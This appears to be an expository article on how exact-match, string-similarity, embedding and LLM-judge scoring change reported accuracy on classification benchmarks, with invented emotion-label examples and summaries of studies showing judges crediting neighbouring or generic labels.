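# Exact-match and LLM-judged accuracy in classification benchmarks when labels overlap

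## What exact match and an LLM judge each measure

A classification benchmark is a collection of items, such as texts or photographs, each with a recorded category called its reference label. The categories the benchmark allows are its label set. Researchers usually report a program's accuracy, the share of items it puts into the right category. For example, if the label set is positive and negative, and a film review has the reference label negative, a program that answers "negative" is counted as correct.

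A traditional classifier scores each label and returns the one with the highest score, so its answer is always in the label set. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, describes computing accuracy as mechanical once people accept the reference label. But a large language model answers in words. It may write "negative", "Negative." or "the reviewer hated it", and somebody has to decide which of these count as correct. Exact match accepts an answer only if it equals the reference label, usually after a program has standardized case and punctuation. An LLM judge is a second language model that reads the answer and the reference label and decides whether the answer is correct.

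The choice between exact match and an LLM judge matters most when a benchmark's labels overlap in meaning or membership, so that one item can seem to fit several. ImageNet, a photo collection that researchers have long used to test image recognition, has 1,000 classes, including both "notebook computer" and "laptop". A judge that looks for similar meaning can credit an answer that names the wrong one of two overlapping labels, which raises reported accuracy even though the classifier is no better. Exact match avoids that error but rejects correct answers in unexpected words.

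### Choosing from a list and answering freely

Benchmarks differ in whether they show the model its options. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested models on ImageNet in three ways. In the multiple-choice version, the model saw four class names, one of them correct. In the closed-world version, the prompt contained all 1,000 names and the model had to return one. In the open-world version, the prompt contained no list, only a few sample answers to show how specific a reply should be.

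These are different tasks, and a model's score on one is weak evidence of its score on another. A short list of options can reveal the answer. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model to pick answers on MMLU-Pro, a ten-option exam benchmark, without seeing the questions. It was right 41% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

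Even when the prompt lists the class names, a model may answer with a name that isn't on the list. Kisel and colleagues found that models did this more often as the list grew, and that earlier work had scored all such replies as wrong. They instead mapped each of these replies to the closest class name. For one model, Qwen3-VL, this gave the correct class for 38.75% of them.

Free answers also complicate scoring because the model may use a synonym, such as "sofa" where the label is "couch". It may also give a generic answer that is true of the item but too broad to identify its category, such as "dog" for a photo of a pug.

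### Six ways to score an answer

In its strictest form, exact match compares two strings character by character. In *Automating Categorization of Scientific Texts with In-Context Learning and Prompt-Chaining*, Shahi and Hummel (2026) had language models sort 24,911 papers into research fields. They give the example of a model that scores zero because it answers "Social" where the label is "Social Science".

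Normalised match first removes differences that don't affect meaning, so "madison" matches "Madison". Researchers choose how much to remove. Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, strip surrounding spaces and convert text to lower case. *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (2025) also ignores the order of list items, duplicates and rounding errors. Both papers call the result exact match, so two "exact match" scores can follow different rules. Sebastian Raschka advises choosing normalisation rules that suit the task in advance, rather than adjusting them after seeing the model's mistakes.

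Text inclusion accepts any answer that contains the reference label, which helps with wordy models. For example, "The object in the image is a sofa" passes for "sofa". But text inclusion is a poor test of whether the answer and the label mean the same thing. *On Large Multimodal Models as Open-World Image Classifiers* (2025) notes that the method rejects "labrador" when the label is "labrador dog" and accepts wrong answers such as "trash can" when the label is "can". An answer like "annoyance rather than anger" would pass whether the label was "annoyance" or "anger".

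Fuzzy string matching tolerates small differences in spelling. It usually starts from the Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into the other. Shahi and Hummel convert this into a similarity:

similarity = 1 − (distance ÷ length of the longer string)

Shahi and Hummel accept any fuzzy-match score above 0.7. The misspelling "anoyance" is missing one of the nine letters in "annoyance", so it scores 0.89 and passes, as it should. But "hydrology" also passes against "hydrogeology", with 0.75, though these are different sciences. "Computer Science" scores only 0.53 against "Computer Science & Engineering" and fails, though they give this pair as an example of a near miss. *Beyond Exact Match* (2026), on extracting product details from text, instead compares the shorter string with the best-fitting stretch of the longer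 one, so "Fiji" scores 100 out of 100 against "Fiji Natural Artesian Water". "Computer Science" would also score 100 and pass that paper's threshold of 80. A fuzzy-match score therefore means little without its formula and threshold.

Embedding similarity leaves spelling behind. A model turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with related meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The grader then computes the cosine of the angle between the answer's vector and the label's:

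cosine similarity = (a · b) ÷ (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Shahi and Hummel again count anything above 0.7 as a match. "Sofa" can now match "couch". But related words are close whether or not they mean the same thing, and a single answer can exceed the threshold for two labels. The mapping that Kisel and colleagues used compares the answer with every class name, keeps the nearest, and checks that one class against the reference label, without using a threshold.

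An LLM judge scores answers by following an instruction rather than a formula. Ilia and Aziz give their judge the question, a list of reference answers and the model's answer, and tell it to reply True if the answer is semantically equivalent to any of the references and False otherwise. Such a judge can match "the FBI" to "Federal Bureau of Investigation", an example from *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026). Other judges assess answers without a reference. Chandak and colleagues use "LLM-as-a-judge" only for judging without a reference, and call judging with one "answer matching". On competition mathematics problems, where software can verify the answers, giving one judge, DeepSeek v3, a reference raised its agreement with the verified results from 0.72 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement.

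LLM judges are now common, but researchers seldom check them against human verdicts. Ilia and Aziz surveyed 67 papers from 2020 to 2026 on measuring uncertainty in generated text. Of these, 26 used an LLM judge and 14 used exact or fuzzy matching. Of the 61 papers that automated the grading, 14 compared the grader with human verdicts. The survey excluded papers that dealt only with classification, where practice may differ.

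### Two kinds of grading error

An LLM judge can be good at accepting right answers but poor at rejecting wrong ones, so papers that seem to disagree about LLM judges can both be accurate. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* describes LLM judges as reliable at recognising equivalent answers, while *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* calls its judge lenient, with a high false positive rate.

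Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. Both require a stated rule for what counts as correct. So does true accuracy, which is the share of answers that are correct under that rule when it is applied without error. In practice, careful human checking has to substitute for error-free application.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how these quantities fix the number a judge reports. Write θ for true accuracy, q₁ for sensitivity and q₀ for specificity. The judge accepts a fraction q₁ of the correct answers and a fraction 1 − q₀ of the wrong ones, so on average

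judged accuracy = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Judged accuracy here is the share of answers that the judge accepts. A judge that accepts every answer has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, and every classifier it grades scores 100%.

Sensitivity and specificity also apply to exact match. When the reference label is correct, its specificity is close to perfect, because an answer identical to the label is hardly ever wrong. Its sensitivity is lower. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) cites earlier findings that exact match misses many correct answers from language models, and Ilia and Aziz placed it among the bad graders for trivia questions. Trivia answers, however, have no fixed list of permitted wordings. Exact match should miss fewer correct answers from a classifier that has seen the label set, because the classifier should be much less likely to use other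 wording.

### An invented example

Suppose a classifier, model A, names the emotion in each of 1,000 texts. The label set is anger, annoyance, sadness and disappointment, and each text has one reference label. Neighbouring labels are different labels in the same set that are close in meaning. Here, anger and annoyance are neighbouring labels, as are sadness and disappointment.

The numbers are fictional, but all four labels come from GoEmotions, a set of about 58,000 Reddit comments that people labeled with 27 emotions or "neutral" (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020). The guidelines define annoyance as "mild anger, irritation" and disappointment as a form of "sadness or displeasure". Ratings of anger and annoyance were strongly and positively correlated. When the researchers merged the categories into broader groups, they put annoyance with anger, and disappointment with sadness.

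In the invented example, an answer is correct if it names the reference category, in any wording. Naming the neighbouring label gets no credit here, though whether it ever should is a separate decision. Model A gives the exact reference label for 600 texts. For another 50 it gives a synonym, such as "rage" for anger. The other 350 answers are wrong: 250 name the neighbouring label and 100 name a distant one, such as sadness for an angry text. The judge accepts every exact match, 90% of the synonyms, 60% of the neighbouring labels and 5% of the distant ones.

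| Model A's answer (invented data) | Answers | Correct under the rule | Exact match accepts | Judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference label | 600 | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Synonym of the reference label | 50 | 50 | 0 | 45 |
| Neighbouring label | 250 | 0 | 0 | 150 |
| Distant label | 100 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 1,000 | 650 | 600 | 800 |

In an invented case where true accuracy is 65%, exact match gives 60% and the LLM judge gives 80%. Exact match is much closer, although it is the cruder measure.

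The gap is judged accuracy minus exact-match accuracy, here 20 points. It comes from 200 judge-only answers, which the judge accepts and exact match rejects. Of these, 45 are correct synonyms that exact match missed, which account for 4.5 points of the gap. The other 155 are wrong under the rule, and the 15.5 points they add to judged accuracy are the inflation.

Inflation is also slightly larger than the gap between the judged score and the true accuracy. The judge wrongly rejected 5 synonyms, which lowered model A's score by half a point and left the gap at 15 points. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel, so a judge that rejected more correct answers could give a score closer to the true 65% while accepting just as many wrong ones.

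The invented judge has a sensitivity of 645/650, or 99.2%, and a specificity of 195/350, or 55.7%. Exact match has a sensitivity of 92.3% and a specificity of 100%. Putting the judge's figures into the formula from Lee and colleagues gives 0.992 × 0.65 + 0.443 × 0.35 = 0.80, which matches the reported score.

The specificity of 55.7% depends on the label set as well as the judge, because it averages the judge's rejection rates of 95% for distant labels and 40% for neighbouring ones. If all 350 of model A's errors had been distant, its measured accuracy under the same judge would have been about 66%, barely above its true accuracy. A judge that performs well on a benchmark with clearly separate categories may therefore perform badly on one where they overlap.

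The two headline scores don't show any of this. Exact match would still be 60% and the judge's score 80% if all 200 judge-only answers were synonyms of the correct labels. In that case, true accuracy would be at least 80%, and the judge would not have inflated the score. Someone has to read the judge-only answers to tell the two cases apart.

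## How far the score moves when the grader changes

When researchers score the same answers with two graders, any difference in the score comes from the grading. Published differences range from almost nothing to more than 80 points. The LLM judge usually gives the higher score.

### Image labels at four levels of detail

*On Large Multimodal Models as Open-World Image Classifiers* covers 13 models and ten datasets. The researchers showed each model a picture, asked "What type of object is in this image?" and gave no list of classes. Two datasets contain everyday objects and places. Three contain textures, human actions and satellite views. Another three, which the researchers call fine-grained, contain flowers, dishes and pets. The last two, which they call very fine-grained, contain 196 kinds of car, labelled by make, model and year, and 100 kinds of aircraft.

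The researchers scored every answer in four ways: by text inclusion, by an LLM judge and by two kinds of embedding similarity. The judge, Llama 3.2 3B, outputs 1 or 0. Semantic similarity compares the whole answer with the label. Concept similarity splits the answer into parts before comparing them with the label, so that the extra words in "a photo of an elephant in the room" don't lower its score.

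For all 13 models the judge's score was far above text inclusion. The difference, averaged over the ten datasets, ran from 31 to 39 points. Some of that credit is deserved, since text inclusion rejects "mobile phone" when the label is "cellphone". The results for cars and aircraft are much harder to defend. Five of the models show the pattern:

| Model | Text inclusion (%) | LLM judge (%) | Concept similarity (× 100) |
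|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 0.0 | 76.7 | 32.4 |
| Idefics2 8B | 0.0 | 67.0 | 33.6 |
| Qwen2-VL 2B | 12.9 | 60.7 | 62.3 |
| LLaVA-NeXT (Mistral 7B) | 1.4 | 47.2 | 46.9 |
| InternVL2 8B | 2.3 | 32.5 | 49.4 |

Of the 13 models, LLaVA-OneVision 7B has the highest judge score and the lowest concept similarity, while InternVL2 8B has the lowest judge score and the second-highest concept similarity. Models that rank higher on one measure tend to rank lower on the other. The rank correlation calculated from the published scores is about −0.63, where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means exactly reversed ones.

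Other figures also make the 76.7% hard to believe. The same judge gave the same model only 53.2% on everyday objects and places, which should be easier to recognise than the make, model and year of a car. CLIP and SigLIP, two older models that compare a picture with every name on a list, scored 51.7% and 69.2% on the cars and aircraft, even though they had the list of classes and LLaVA-OneVision did not.

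Generic answers are the most likely explanation. The researchers asked the judge whether the answer was a good reply to the question "What type of object is in this image?", given the reference label, and a generic answer such as "car" is a good reply to that question. They told the judge to accept any answer that "describes the target", without showing it the other classes or asking whether the answer distinguished between them. They also told it to accept a related answer when the label itself was generic. That is the opposite case, but a small model might well confuse the two.

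The examples in the paper fit this explanation. For a caprese salad, the judge accepted "food" and rejected "creamy sauce", which had the higher concept similarity. For a Caesar salad, it accepted "food" and rejected "pasta salad". In these cases the judge accepted broad answers and rejected specific wrong ones.

The researchers separated the two kinds of answer by the judge's verdict and by whether concept similarity reached 0.6, a threshold they describe as arbitrary. They called answers that the judge accepted but that scored below 0.6 "correct but generic". The published averages imply a minimum size for this group. LLaVA-OneVision 7B had an average concept similarity of 0.324 on cars and aircraft. At most 54% of its answers could have reached 0.6, because 54% scoring exactly 0.6 and the rest scoring zero would already produce that average (0.54 × 0.6 = 0.324). The judge accepted 76.7%,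 so at least about 23% of all the model's answers were "correct but generic". The true share is probably much larger, since "car" and the name of a car are unlikely to have a similarity of zero.

Under text inclusion, a reply such as "Honda Accord" scores zero if the label also gives the body style and year, so a score of 0.0 doesn't mean that the model recognised none of the cars. Neither number is a good estimate of how often the model identified the car.

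Some of the vagueness came from the question. When the researchers asked "What type of flower is in this image?" instead of asking about an object, and made similar changes for five other datasets, an average of 12.5% of generic answers became specific. Adding "Be specific" to the original prompt backfired, and all the models made more mistakes. Naming the right kind of category in the question can therefore reduce the gap without changing the grader.

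The grader also affected the comparison between general-purpose and specialised models. On five of the datasets, CLIP scored 75.5% when choosing from the list. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was far behind CLIP when graded by text inclusion (39.0%) but slightly ahead when graded by the judge (77.3%).

The models and the judge are all old, and the judge has only three billion parameters. A current judge would probably make fewer careless errors. But even a better judge could still accept "car" under the same instructions, because they don't require a more specific answer.

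### A strict judge and a loose string match

One result on farm images goes in the other direction. In *Are vision-language models ready to zero-shot replace supervised classification models in agriculture?*, Ranario and Earles (2025) tested general-purpose models on plant diseases, pests, species and the condition of produce. The version from late 2026 covers eight models and 220 classification datasets, with up to five images per class. In the open-ended part, each model answered in one sentence without seeing the list of classes.

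The researchers scored these sentences by fuzzy matching and with an LLM judge. The fuzzy matcher computed three measures of string similarity and accepted an answer if the highest was at least 0.6. One of these measures compares only the best-matching stretch of text, so an answer could pass by containing one word of a longer label. The researchers gave the judge the full list of classes and instructed it to reject any answer that didn't rule out the other classes.

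| Model | Fuzzy matching, % (rank) | LLM judge, % (rank) | Judge minus fuzzy, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 45.8 (1) | 36.4 (1) | −9.4 |
| MiniCPM-V-4.7 | 43.6 (2) | 26.2 (6) | −17.4 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 41.9 (3) | 27.7 (4) | −14.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 40.6 (4) | 29.7 (2) | −10.9 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Bolt | 39.8 (5) | 26.3 (5) | −13.4 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 34.2 (6) | 29.5 (3) | −4.7 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 31.8 (7) | 25.0 (7) | −6.9 |
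| Ministral-3-14B | 29.3 (8) | 13.8 (8) | −15.6 |

Every model scored 4.7 to 17.4 points higher with fuzzy matching. MiniCPM fell from second place to sixth, though only 0.1 points behind fifth. Gemma-4-31B rose from sixth to third. The best model and the two worst kept their places.

The difference was largest for diseases, at 4.9 to 23.7 points. Ranario and Earles suggest this is because disease names share words such as "leaf", "spot" and "blight", which a one-sentence answer is likely to contain anyway. If so, the string matcher credited neighbouring labels because they are spelled alike, much as an LLM judge can credit them because they are close in meaning.

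For quality and maturity labels, the order reversed, and the judge scored six of the eight models 2.4 to 11.3 points higher than fuzzy matching did. These labels are ordinary condition words, and the judge accepts paraphrases that are spelled very differently, such as "healthy" for "fresh". The reversal does not show up in an overall average, because gains on one kind of label offset losses on another.

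Changing the scorer moved results more than any other choice the researchers varied. Drawing a multiple-choice question's wrong options from other datasets instead of the same one changed accuracy by 3.2 to 7.6 points. Changing how often "None of the above" was the right answer changed it by up to 7.7 points, and removing the "I don't know" option changed it by at most 2.7 points.

These numbers have two limitations. First, Gemma-4-31B was both the judge and one of the models tested. Its score fell least when the judge replaced the fuzzy matcher, and the researchers acknowledge that self-judging may be part of the reason. Second, the study compares the judge with fuzzy matching, which accepts everything that exact match accepts and a good deal more. A judge can give lower scores than fuzzy matching and still give higher scores than exact match, so the negative differences in the table don't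 rule out inflation by the judge.

An earlier version of the same study found the opposite. It used 26 datasets and a different judge, GPT-OSS-20B, which was prompted to check, among other things, whether two labels were "synonyms or related terms". For the two models whose results are broken down by subject, the judge gave higher scores than fuzzy matching in every category, by 1 to 14 points. The leading model also depended on the grader. GPT-5 led Gemini 3 Pro by 20.8% to 20.3% under fuzzy matching, but Gemini led under the judge.

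The researchers changed the datasets, the models, the judge, its instructions and the string-matching formula between the two versions, so we can't tell from the published results which change reversed the difference. But neither string matching nor the LLM judge was consistently the stricter grader, even within one project. The earlier version also called its fuzzy score "exact match accuracy", although an answer could pass just by resembling the label.

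### Wordy answers about a text

For text, Ho, Boudin and colleagues (2025) made a detailed comparison in *LLM-as-a-Judge*, though on question answering rather than classification. They gave eight language models 4,193 questions from four datasets. Each question came with a passage containing the information needed to answer it. The models could phrase their answers freely, and the datasets recorded a short reference answer for each question.

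In the main comparison, the researchers counted every exact match as correct and sent only the remaining answers to a judge, so the judge could raise a score but not lower it. Every score rose by between 15.9 and 81.9 points, depending on the model, dataset and judge. The largest increase was for Mixtral 8x7B on the HotpotQA dataset, from 7.1% with exact match to 89.0% with the judge.

Most of such an increase could be legitimate. Exact match rejects "Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)" when the reference is "EPA", and "93.5%" when the reference is "93.5", so it can penalise a model for its style. On DROP, a dataset with many numerical answers, Qwen2 72B scored 13.9% under exact match, below the smaller Qwen2 7B at 18.1%. All three judges reversed that order, and the strictest gave the larger model 78.3% and the smaller one 48.5%. The larger model's low exact-match score seems more likely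 to come from extra words than from poorer understanding of the passages.

This differs from the results for cars and aircraft, where the judge's ranking looked wrong. A change in ranking shows that two graders disagree, but not which one is wrong.

The three judges also disagreed with one another. For Mistral 7B's answers on Quoref, a dataset about who or what a passage refers to, exact match gave 1.2%, while the judges gave 57.9%, 65.6% and 80.5%. The judges' scores differed by up to 22.6 points even though they all had the same instructions.

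Human checks suggest that the lower figure was the better one. Ho and colleagues labelled 1,288 answers by hand and measured how well each judge's verdicts correlated with their own. Qwen 2.5 72B had the highest average correlation, at 0.85, followed by Llama 3.3 70B at 0.75 and Mistral 7B at 0.65. Qwen was also the strictest of the three for every model on every dataset, so the other two judges probably gave some credit that the human checkers would have withheld.

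Exact match had a correlation of only 0.22 with the human checkers' judgments, but that figure probably understates how well the two agree. None of the hand-checked answers from Llama 3.1 70B matched its reference exactly, whereas between 34% and 61% of that model's answers did across the full datasets. A representative sample of this size would almost certainly have included some exact matches. With so few in the sample, exact match could rarely mark an answer correct when the human checkers did.

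### Answers that are unique names

The choice of grader hardly matters when an answer has no synonyms and nothing closely resembles it. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight language models on 150 invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, then asked the models for the missing name. They graded the answers with a simple program that looked for the reference name inside each answer, and with an LLM judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

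The two graders produced similar accuracies for all eight models throughout training. Davidson and colleagues say the program is reliable because the names are so distinctive that a model is very unlikely to produce one by chance. They name the judge as their grader in one place and the program in another, but the scores are so close that the choice makes little difference. They compare average accuracies, so they could miss disagreements over single answers that cancel out. There is little room for disagreement, though, because a name like "Hoibalbali" has no everyday synonym that the program would miss and no neighbouring label that the judge might accept by mistake.

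### What the size of the gap depends on

If the judge accepts every exact match, the gap is the product of two shares:

gap = (1 − exact-match accuracy) × acceptance rate

The acceptance rate is the share of exact-match rejections that the judge accepts. In the invented emotion example, exact match rejects 40% of model A's answers and the judge accepts half of those, which gives the 20-point gap. In the largest case from Ho and colleagues, exact match rejected 92.9% of the answers and the judge accepted about 88% of those. In their smallest case, the figures were 47.3% and about 34%.

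Switching from exact match to an LLM judge can't raise a model's score by more than the share of answers that exact match marks wrong. A model with an exact-match accuracy of 90% can gain at most 10 points, however lenient the judge. If a model scores close to zero on exact match because it writes full sentences or because the labels are long, the gap can be almost any size.

The acceptance rate depends on the judge's instructions and on how many of the rejected answers are synonyms, generic answers or neighbouring labels.

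Showing the classifier its label set should reduce the gap but may not reduce the inflation. Suppose the invented model A is now given the four emotion labels and returns the exact reference label for the 50 texts where it previously used a synonym. Its other answers stay the same. Exact-match accuracy rises from 60% to 65%. Judged accuracy rises only from 80% to 80.5%, because the judge had already accepted 45 of the 50 synonyms. The gap falls from 20 points to 15.5, all of which is now inflation.

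None of these four studies measured the gap for text classification, where the labels might be emotions, customers' intentions or medical codes. These tasks differ from the ones above in ways that affect both shares of the gap. A classifier that chooses from a short list gives fewer reworded answers for a judge to mark correct than a model answering questions freely. It also has similar labels to confuse, unlike a model recalling an invented name. For classification benchmarks, a gap as large as those in question answering would be a reason to suspect the judge.

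## Why a judge accepts a neighbouring label

An LLM judge inflates a score when the classifier often gives a particular wrong label and the judge often accepts it. This tends to happen when labels overlap, because a classifier mostly confuses categories that resemble each other, and a judge is most likely to treat the names of those categories as equivalent.

### Errors multiplied by acceptances

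Suppose that every answer comes from the label set. Let C(i,j) be the share of all items that have reference label i and receive the answer j. Laid out as a grid, these shares are the classifier's confusion matrix. Let A(i,j) be the chance that the judge accepts answer j when the reference label is i. This second grid is the acceptance matrix. Each pair of labels adds C(i,j) × A(i,j) to the score, so

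judged accuracy = Σ C(i,j) × A(i,j), summed over all pairs of i and j

Exact match counts only the pairs where i and j are the same label. If an answer that names a different label gets no credit under the stated rule, the remaining pairs add up to the inflation:

inflation = Σ C(i,j) × A(i,j), summed over the pairs where i ≠ j

Take the version of the invented emotion example in which model A chooses from the four labels. It gives the reference label for 65% of the texts, the neighbouring label for 25% and a distant label for 10%. Suppose also that the four labels are equally common and that model A does equally well on each. The texts with the reference label anger then contribute the following:

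| Model A's answer to an angry text (invented data) | Share of all texts, C (%) | Chance of acceptance, A | Added to judged accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 16.25 | 1.00 | 16.25 |
| Annoyance | 6.25 | 0.60 | 3.75 |
| Sadness | 1.25 | 0.05 | 0.0625 |
| Disappointment | 1.25 | 0.05 | 0.0625 |
| Total | 25 | | 20.125 |

The other three labels contribute the same amount, so judged accuracy is 4 × 20.125 = 80.5%. Inflation accounts for 15.5 points of this, and 15 of those come from neighbouring labels.

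The inflation is this large because model A's errors are concentrated on the neighbouring label, which the judge often accepts. If the wrong answers, 35% of the total, were spread evenly over the three wrong labels, only 11.7% of all answers would name the neighbour. The inflation would then be 11.7 × 0.6 + 23.3 × 0.05, or about 8.2 points, which is roughly half as large, with the same error rate and the same judge.

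Real classifiers do concentrate their errors on neighbouring labels. *DOFA-CLIP* (2025), on satellite and aerial images, lists "annual crop" with "permanent crop" and "mine" with "quarry" among its model's common confusions. *DRAGON* (2026) sorts software projects by topic, and its classifier often labels a "web application" as a "website". In one image collection examined in *CAPT* (2026), a classifier mistook "cougar_body" for "cougar_face" eight times and made almost no other errors on that class.

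But the labels a classifier often confuses are not always close in meaning. The *DOFA-CLIP* model also mixes up "ship" and "harbor", presumably because ships and harbors appear in the same pictures. A judge that compares the two names would have little reason to accept one for the other, so C would be high and A low for this pair.

A lenient judge would add little to the score on tasks where few wrong answers are close to the right one. *Eye-Q* (2026), for example, asks models to solve picture puzzles whose answers are words or phrases. The researchers compared the wrong answers with the right ones by embedding similarity and found that most were not close.

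### What guessing scores under a judge

A program that ignores the text and picks one of the four emotion labels at random scores 25% by exact match. Under the invented judge it scores much more. With equally common labels, the random answer is equally likely to be the reference label, its neighbour or either of the two distant labels, so

judged score for guessing = (1 + 0.6 + 0.05 + 0.05) ÷ 4 = 42.5%

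A judged score of 50% on this benchmark is therefore only 7.5 points better than guessing, although it looks 25 points better.

The same calculation works for other label sets. Suppose there are K labels and each has n neighbours. If the judge accepts a neighbour with probability a and a distant label with probability d, random guessing scores

[1 + n × a + (K − 1 − n) × d] ÷ K

With 1,000 labels and one neighbour each, the hypothetical judge would mark 5.2% of random answers correct, compared with 0.1% under exact match. Almost all of that 5.2% comes from the judge's 5% acceptance rate for distant labels, because rare careless acceptances add up on a long list. On a short list, most of the undeserved credit comes from neighbours.

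Guessing scores even higher under the judge when two neighbouring labels are common. If 40% of the invented texts were angry, 40% annoyed, 10% sad and 10% disappointed, a program that always answered "anger" would score 40% by exact match and 65% under the judge.

Suppose a classifier always recognises the broader group (anger and annoyance, or sadness and disappointment) but picks between the two labels at random. It scores 50% by exact match. The judge also accepts 60% of its wrong answers, which raises its judged accuracy to 80%. In the original version of the example, model A had the same judged accuracy with a true accuracy of 65%. A model that can often tell anger from annoyance can therefore get the same judged score as one that can't tell them apart at all.

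### The judge sees one pair at a time

The acceptance matrix is an input to the formula, so the formula doesn't explain why the matrix's values are high for neighbouring labels. Several explanations are plausible, and researchers have tested some better than others.

A typical judge receives the question, the reference label and the answer. It doesn't receive the full list of labels, which would show that the benchmark treats "annoyance" and "anger" as separate categories. In ordinary conversation, calling an angry comment annoyed is more or less right, so the judge can reasonably accept "annoyance" when the reference label is "anger".

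This explanation is conjecture. Ranario and Earles gave their later judge the full list of classes, but their results don't isolate the effect of the list. The closest parallel is in entity matching, the task of finding records that describe the same thing. *Match, Compare, or Select?* (2024) distinguishes between asking a language model whether two records match and asking it to select the match from a list of candidates. Selecting lets the model compare the candidates with one another, but accuracy depended on the right record's position in the list. A judge that sees the whole label set might also be sensitive to the order of the labels.

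### The instruction doesn't define "same meaning"

Researchers often prompt a judge to decide whether two answers are semantically equivalent but don't specify how close the meanings must be. The right threshold depends on the label set. "Mine" and "quarry" could count as the same thing in a land-use survey but not in a benchmark that lists them as separate labels.

Language models can accept related concepts as equivalent when they have to judge equivalence themselves. *GenOM* (2025) uses a language model to match entries across medical vocabularies, and it wrongly matched biperiden, a drug for the symptoms of Parkinson's disease, with biperiden hydrochloride. Descriptions of the two substances are very similar, but the vocabularies treat them as separate concepts. This is a single example, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur.

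A yes-or-no question may make the problem worse, because it gives the judge no way to mark an answer as related but not the same. In *Benchmarking Resource-Efficient LLMs for Research Topic Ontology Generation in the Biomedical Field*, Aggarwal, Salatino and colleagues (2026) gave small language models pairs of medical topics and four defined choices: broader, narrower, same-as and other. With a standard prompt, the best model, Gemma 2 9B, never chose "same-as" wrongly, but it found only 28% of the pairs that were the same. It overused "broader" instead, and was right for only 57% of the pairs it labelled that way.

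This suggests that a model can stop treating related terms as equivalent when it has another category for them, but that it then misses true synonyms. However, Aggarwal and colleagues did not ask the models a yes-or-no question about the same pairs, so the effect of the extra choices is still conjecture.

### A generic answer is true of the item

There is direct evidence that judges are lenient towards generic answers. In *On Large Multimodal Models as Open-World Image Classifiers*, the judge accepted "car" for specific car models, which is probably an example of this leniency.

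*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) tested older judges on answers to trivia questions and sorted one model's wrong answers by type. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98.3% of the answers that named the wrong person or thing, and Llama 3 70B rejected 96.6%. For underspecified answers, the rates were 33.9% and 23.3%. One such answer listed the Tudor monarchs as "Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth", without the numbers needed to identify which Edward, Mary and Elizabeth were meant.

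The same two judges were therefore strict or lenient depending on the kind of error. Their high rejection rate for wrong names is only partly reassuring for category labels, because two monarchs are clearly different people, while anger and annoyance overlap.

A classifier that must choose from the label set can still give a generic answer, because one label may include another, as sadness partly includes disappointment. If the reference label is disappointment, the answer "sadness" is arguably true of the text but less specific. If the reference label is sadness, the answer "disappointment" adds a detail that may be false. A judge might therefore accept "sadness" for disappointment more readily than "disappointment" for sadness, which would make A(i,j) and A(j,i) differ. Thakur and colleagues didn't test pairs of labels, but their results make this plausible.

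### The judge and the classifier may share confusions

If the classifier is also a language model, the judge may find the same categories hard to tell apart. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the multiple-choice answers of hundreds of models. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time on one leaderboard, compared with 33% expected by chance, and 42% of the time on another, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models agreed more often on their errors, so a stronger judge does not necessarily avoid the problem.

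Other studies also find that judges share errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looked at 92 errors that a different kind of model, called Jev Noul, made on HealthBench, a medical benchmark. Three LLM judges repeated those errors 55.8% of the time, compared with 27.5% expected if the errors had been independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine LLM judges were all wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. About half of these shared mistakes came from choosing the label "contradiction" too often.

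Kim and colleagues also showed how shared errors can raise a score. They used each model's answers as an answer key and graded the other models against it. Each judge overrated models weaker than itself because it counted the mistakes it shared with them as correct.

A judge that sees the reference label doesn't have to work out the answer, so errors it shares with the classifier should matter less. They could still matter if the judge also reads the item. If a sarcastic comment misleads the classifier into answering "annoyance", the judge may also read the comment that way and accept "annoyance" as a fair description. The judge would then accept "annoyance" more often on angry texts that the classifier labels "annoyance" than on angry texts in general, and A(i,j) would have to be an average over only the texts the classifier labels that way. No study here measured this effect with reference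 labels, so it too is conjecture.

### Judges lean towards accepting

Researchers have tested judges' general tendency to accept answers more thoroughly, though mostly on tasks without a label set. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) compared 60 judge designs, combining ten models, three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort. Each judge used reference answers to decide whether Gemini 3.1 Pro had correctly answered 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions. The judges were right 96.5% of the time on average.

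When they were wrong, they usually accepted a wrong answer. Such false acceptances made up 81.3% of the errors with a basic prompt and 52.4% with a detailed prompt that included rules and worked examples. This is good evidence that the instructions affect leniency. But the share of errors doesn't show how many false acceptances the detailed prompt prevented. The published counts imply the following:

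| Prompt | Errors in 12,000 verdicts | False acceptances (approx.) | False rejections (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 406 | 330 | 76 |
| Detailed | 475 | 249 | 226 |

The detailed prompt removed about 80 false acceptances and added about 150 false rejections, so the judges became stricter but slightly less accurate. Some of the extra rejections may have come directly from the prompt's instruction to reject an answer for one critical error in its reasoning, even if the final answer looked plausible.

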